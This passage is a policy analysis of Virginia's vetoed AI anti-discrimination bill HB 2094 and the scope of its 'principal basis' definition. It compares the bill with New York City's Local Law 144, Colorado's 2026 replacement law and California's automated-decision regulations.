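An employer might instead read the top 40 files carefully and never open the rest. Maldonado, the bill's sponsor, gave a similar example in Pluribus News' *The Virginia lawmaker behind AI anti-discrimination legislation*, an interview from early 2025. She described software that removes women or people of color from the results before human resources staff see them. If a court treated each rejection as a separate decision, the bill would cover the other 360 on both readings, because no human considered them.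 But the employer could argue that its staff oversaw the whole process, or that the tool only did preparatory work for their assessment, so the bill might not have covered Maldonado's own example.

### The objections and the case for a narrow test

Consumer Reports proposed replacing both definitions. A system would be high-risk if it "when deployed, makes, or is a substantial factor in making" a consequential decision, regardless of anyone's intention. A factor would be substantial if it assists in the decision, can alter its outcome and comes from an AI system. This is essentially Colorado's test, and it would have covered all three cases above.

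The letter also argued that the test would be hard to enforce. A company that decided its tool was not the principal basis for its decisions would not have had to make the bill's disclosures, so the attorney general would have had trouble finding the company, let alone showing that it had misread the test. This objection also applies under the meaningful-review reading, because only the employer knows how long its recruiters spend on each file.

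EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to fix "loopholes" in the same two definitions but did not propose replacement wording in their letter. The Senate made none of these changes. After the veto, EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called the bill "almost meaningless in practice". EPIC was counting the exemptions as well as the linking phrase. The phrase alone would not justify that description, because the bill covered fully automatic rejections under any reading of it.

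The bill's supporters defended its narrowness in general terms. Ding called the bill "thoughtful and narrow" and said it targeted the highest-risk uses. Maldonado presented it as a compromise, telling the Senate committee that every stakeholder "got something out of this bill" and had also gone without something (Andrews, *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*). Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the committee they supported the amended version. The Senate then passed it by two votes, so a broader test could easily have caused it to fail.

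A narrow test can also be defended on principle. BSA, a software industry group, made a version of this argument in 2026, though not about HB 2094. It accepted legal rules for AI that decides who gets housing, health care or a job, but thought that many everyday uses carry little risk, such as filling in forms that a human will review later. Applied to hiring, the argument is that nobody is there to catch a mistake in an automatic rejection, while a recruiter can catch one and the employer is already answerable under discrimination law. A narrow test would also have given employers a reason to put a human back into the process. The strength of this argument depends on whether the human does catch mistakes.

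In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI systems, some of which favored candidates of a particular race. With no AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favored one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

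Every participant looked at the candidates and made a choice, so the any-involvement reading would have put decisions like theirs outside the bill. The experiment is weaker evidence about the meaningful-review reading, because it can't show whether a court would have called what participants did "meaningful consideration", and recruiters who answer to an employer might be more careful. But it suggests that a person can take a real part in a decision and still pass on much of the software's bias.

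### New York City's Local Law 144

Consumer Reports and EPIC compared HB 2094 with Local Law 144, a New York City law that has applied to automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

Consumer Reports told senators that the city had used similar language to define "substantial factor". This is not quite right. The city's phrase is "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making", and its rule, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, reproduce it, covers an employer that does any of the following:

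- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or similar output;
- gives that output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

New York City's test depends on how much weight the score gets, while Virginia's depended on human review. The city's rule covers the recruiter who glances at a file and follows the score, because that recruiter relies solely on it. It also covers a recruiter who reads every file but gives the score 40% of the weight, with 30% each for experience and references. HB 2094 would probably have left out the second recruiter on either reading. New York's rule is broader than Virginia's on this point, though narrower than Colorado's.

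EPIC made a better comparison when it said that both laws let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. To study the results in New York, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and check 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

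These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have notified applicants by email, and some may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool because recruiters exercised judgment. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell a lawful absence from a violation. EPIC went too far in describing the experience as "noncompliance". Consumer Reports also overstated the finding when it said that the researchers attributed the low rates partly to the definition. The researchers had offered employers' discretion only as a possible explanation. Wright and colleagues' list of affiliations shows that one of them worked at Consumer Reports, which the letter did not mention.

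Weak enforcement may be a second explanation. New York's state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. If employers had little to fear from the city, many might have ignored even a broad and clear definition.

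Virginia's attorney general would have had stronger investigative powers than the city's department, which Wright and colleagues report relied on complaints and could not investigate proactively. HB 2094 let the attorney general demand documents on reasonable cause to suspect a violation. But outsiders would have had less information. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published audits from New York. HB 2094 required deployers to publish only a summary of how they managed discrimination risks, not their impact assessments, and an employer that considered itself outside the law would not have had to publish even the summary.

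## The veto and later attempts, March 2025 to December 2026

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025, the last day he could act on it. In his veto statement (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he argued that the bill's "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry and would be "especially onerous" for smaller firms and startups without large compliance departments. He also pointed to existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel, and predicted that the bill would cost Virginia jobs and investment.

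Youngkin did not discuss the bill's definitions. He mentioned neither "principal basis" nor human review.

Andrews (2025) pointed out in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that the governor could have sent the bill back with amendments instead of vetoing it. Maldonado had told colleagues in February that she was open to more changes. He didn't ask for any, which suggests that he objected to this kind of law and not just to its wording.

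### Did the narrow test answer the complaints about burden?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business federation, had asked a House subcommittee on 27 January not to pass the bill as drafted, and on 19 February it asked Youngkin to veto it. In both letters, the Chamber argued that nobody had checked which harms Virginia law already covered and that the bill would hurt small businesses. In the second, it added that HB 2094 was not harmonized with the Virginia Human Rights Act and, unlike the state's privacy law, had no explicit relief for small firms. The Chamber did not complain about the linking phrase in either letter.

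The narrow test partly addresses the complaint about burden. The Chamber cited its own finding that 98% of small businesses use a tool that is in some way AI-enabled, but few of those tools would have been high-risk under HB 2094. A shop that uses AI to write its advertisements isn't making a consequential decision. A landlord with six flats would have had a good argument that the bill didn't apply if they read every application carefully, which is easier for a small landlord than for a large one.

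A small firm would still have had to work out whether the bill covered it, and might have needed a lawyer because the definition was so ambiguous. A startup selling a fully automatic screening tool would have had all of a developer's duties, even if it had only a few employees.

The Chamber had a point about existing law, because HB 2094 mostly added procedures for preventing discrimination that was already unlawful. Changing the linking phrase could not have answered that argument. The best reply is that existing law is hard to use without those procedures, since applicants often can't tell that software rejected them, let alone why.

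Maldonado said she was disappointed by the veto. She had described the bill as a balancing act between "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed", according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), and had said the week before that she would try again if the bill failed. She had also said that the task force Youngkin set up in 2024 was not enough because she wanted requirements that "don't expire depending on who's in office", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). The compromise had not won over consumer groups either, and EPIC told Andrews that it was pleased with the veto.

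### The $30 million estimate

Accounts of the veto often mention compliance costs of nearly $30 million, but Youngkin's statement contains no figure. One National Law Review article attributed the amount to unnamed "industry analysts", and another, *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), stated it as fact.

The most likely source of the "nearly $30 million" figure is Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that opposed the bill, but the group put the cost at $290 million. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, gave that number in a Cardinal News opinion piece, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), and CIO Dive reported it from the group's February analysis. The smaller figure may be $290 million with a misplaced decimal point, although it could have come from somewhere else.

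Neither number is a sound basis for judging the bill. Kovacevich did not explain how many businesses the estimate covered or whether it left out those that put a human in charge of decisions. Leaving them out would matter a great deal under the bill's "principal basis" standard. The estimate is also very large, at about 17% of the $1.71 billion he gave as the value of Virginia's whole AI sector. Another opponent, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), warned of costs of $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business, a range too wide to be much use.

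The official estimate covered only the state's costs. The attorney general's office expected to need three more staff at $425,475 a year, according to the fiscal statement on the Virginia Legislative Information System. *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, criticized the lack of any state agency analysis of the wider effect on Virginia's economy. Opponents could fairly say that legislators didn't know what the bill would cost businesses, but the opponents' own figures didn't settle the question.

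### Virginia's 2026 session

Democrats won full control of Virginia's government in November 2025. On 14 November, Maldonado told the employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that she would reintroduce a scaled-back HB 2094 that applied only to health care but still covered impact assessments. She had also worked with chambers of commerce on requirements that seemed too onerous, such as audits, and said too few people had the skills to audit AI systems.

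It is unclear whether she ever filed that bill. The closest known match is HB 668, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 668* (2026), which she filed on 13 January 2026 and which failed in the House on 18 February. It concerned only mental health services. According to the bill tracker LegiList's *HB 668* (2026), it would have let providers use AI for "administrative support" and "supplementary support", both defined terms, and prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy or counseling without a mental health service provider. HB 668 would thus have regulated which tasks AI could do in one profession, whereas HB 2094's coverage depended on how much an AI output contributed to a decision.

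A health insurance bill came closer to HB 2094's subject. Senator Saddam Azlan Salim proposed that insurers using AI to issue an adverse determination notify patients and health care providers and offer an appeal, according to the bill tracker PRIA (2026). If "used" has its ordinary meaning, this covers many more decisions than HB 2094's "principal basis" test, since an insurer can use AI in a decision that a doctor also reviews. The Senate passed the bill on 6 February, but a House committee continued it to 2027 on 23 February.

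The same committee, Communications, Technology and Innovation, stopped many of the year's AI bills. Its chair, Delegate Cliff Hayes, described the three tests he applied in VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). A bill could not conflict with Virginia's privacy law, significantly affect the state budget, or clash with President Donald Trump's executive order on state AI laws.

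Trump had issued the order in December 2025. It created a task force that could sue states over their AI laws, and it directed the commerce secretary to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Virginia's allocation from the broadband program was close to $1.5 billion. Legislators whose bills failed mainly blamed the order, VPM News reported. Maldonado doubted that the order was constitutional. She initially thought her bill on children's use of chatbots was safe because the order let states regulate child safety, but then noted that the White House had warned Utah about a bill that also concerned child safety.

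Hayes had reasons besides the federal threat. He considered many of the bills premature and technically unsound, and said it was "not always the greatest thing to be first". A refiled HB 2094 would have had difficulty meeting his tests because it would have needed new staff in the attorney general's office and closely resembled Colorado's 2024 law. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the order singled out that law as "excessive State regulation".

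Some AI bills did become law. Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026), a law firm's summary of the session, lists one on AI in schools and another that required the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study independent organizations that verify AI systems. The commission, which Hayes leads, had to report by 1 November 2026. The study addresses the shortage of auditors that Maldonado had described, but it imposes no duties on businesses that use AI to make decisions.

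There has been little visible progress since. Maldonado's chatbot bill, HB 635, is listed for the 2027 session, but the latest entry in PRIA's *VA HB635 2027* (2026), dated 21 July, records only that the bill was continued from the previous session.

### Colorado replaces "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in federal court in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm noted that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law, but as of 20 November the law was still due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

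The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology" that a business uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. An output materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions:

- it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, that the business uses in making the decision; and
- it affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

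"Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count. Neither does a tool that only summarizes or organizes information for a human, as long as it doesn't produce a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision.

Colorado's new test is much wider than HB 2094's "principal basis". On either reading, HB 2094 would not have covered an employer whose recruiter reads all 400 job applications and weighs the AI's score against experience and references. Colorado's new law probably does, because the score is more than a trivial factor and affects who gets an interview. The new test may be slightly narrower than Colorado's 2024 definition, which required only that an output could alter the outcome.

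Other definitions are wider than Virginia's too. The technology doesn't have to use machine learning, so a programmed rule that rejects tenants whose rent would exceed 40% of their income could count. A deployer is covered because of how it uses a tool, whatever the vendor intended, but a developer must provide documents only for uses it marketed, configured or contracted for. "Consumer" expressly includes employees and job applicants. Insurers and health care businesses are exempt for much of their regulated work, but not for hiring, which several of Virginia's exemptions covered.

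Colorado paired this wider test with lighter duties. Its replacement law drops the duty of reasonable care and requires no impact assessments. Businesses must instead give notice that they use the technology, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, keep records and let people correct their data. A business worried about cost might prefer Colorado's "materially influence" test with these duties to Virginia's "principal basis" test with heavier ones.

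Enough human review could take a decision outside Virginia's bill, whereas Colorado lets a person request human review after an adverse outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". A recruiter who approves 360 rejections in half an hour would fail that standard, but Colorado's law would apply to the employer even if the recruiter met it.

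The attorney general can write rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions. The first draft of these rules, from 11 August 2026, would also extend duties to "midstream developers", according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). These seem similar to the companies between developer and deployer that Virginia's Senate committee had dropped.

In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that Colorado's definition of "materially influence" was broader than comparable rules elsewhere. After a revised draft appeared on 6 October, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption of material influence and give businesses at least 12 more months. Jordan Crenshaw had also signed the Chamber's two letters about HB 2094, which did not object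 to the bill's linking phrase, "principal basis". The Chamber may have considered that phrase narrow enough, although comments on detailed rules also tend to focus more on wording than letters opposing a whole bill do.

### California's "substantially replace"

California's test is closer to Virginia's. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations on automated decisions on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (*CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements specific to it, which include a right to information about how a business uses the technology.

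The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. As Faegre Drinker (2025) quoted the definition, this means that a business "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement". That is almost the structure of "principal basis", but California specified what the human has to do. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
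- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This removes most of the ambiguity in Virginia's "or". A recruiter who clicks "approve" on a list of rejections does not count as involved under California's rules, so the rules apply. If "principal basis" excludes decisions with any human involvement, California's rules are wider. If it excludes only decisions with meaningful human review, the two are close, though California's rules may still be slightly wider. For example, if a junior recruiter studies every file but cannot overrule the score, California's rules apply, while Virginia's bill might have treated the recruiter's work as meaningful consideration.

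| | HB 2094 | Colorado's 2026 law | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking phrase | "principal basis" | "materially influence" | "substantially replace" |
| Duties begin | never | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Automatic rejection | covered | covered | covered |
| Recruiter glances and follows the score | depends on the reading | covered | covered |
| Recruiter weighs the score with other factors | not covered | probably covered | not covered if the recruiter meets all three conditions |

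An earlier, broader version of California's rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, which could have included a tool whose score a recruiter weighs. The agency simplified the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism, according to Faegre Drinker. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* compared the exception for human involvement to European privacy law, which focuses on fully automated decisions. European law is a more obvious model than HB 2094, and the similarity to HB 2094 doesn't show that California copied Virginia.

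California's conditions are easier to check than "meaningful consideration", but they don't guarantee independent judgment. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, many participants followed biased advice they were free to reject. A recruiter who did the same after analyzing each file could still satisfy California's test, and the employer would then have no duties under these rules for that decision.
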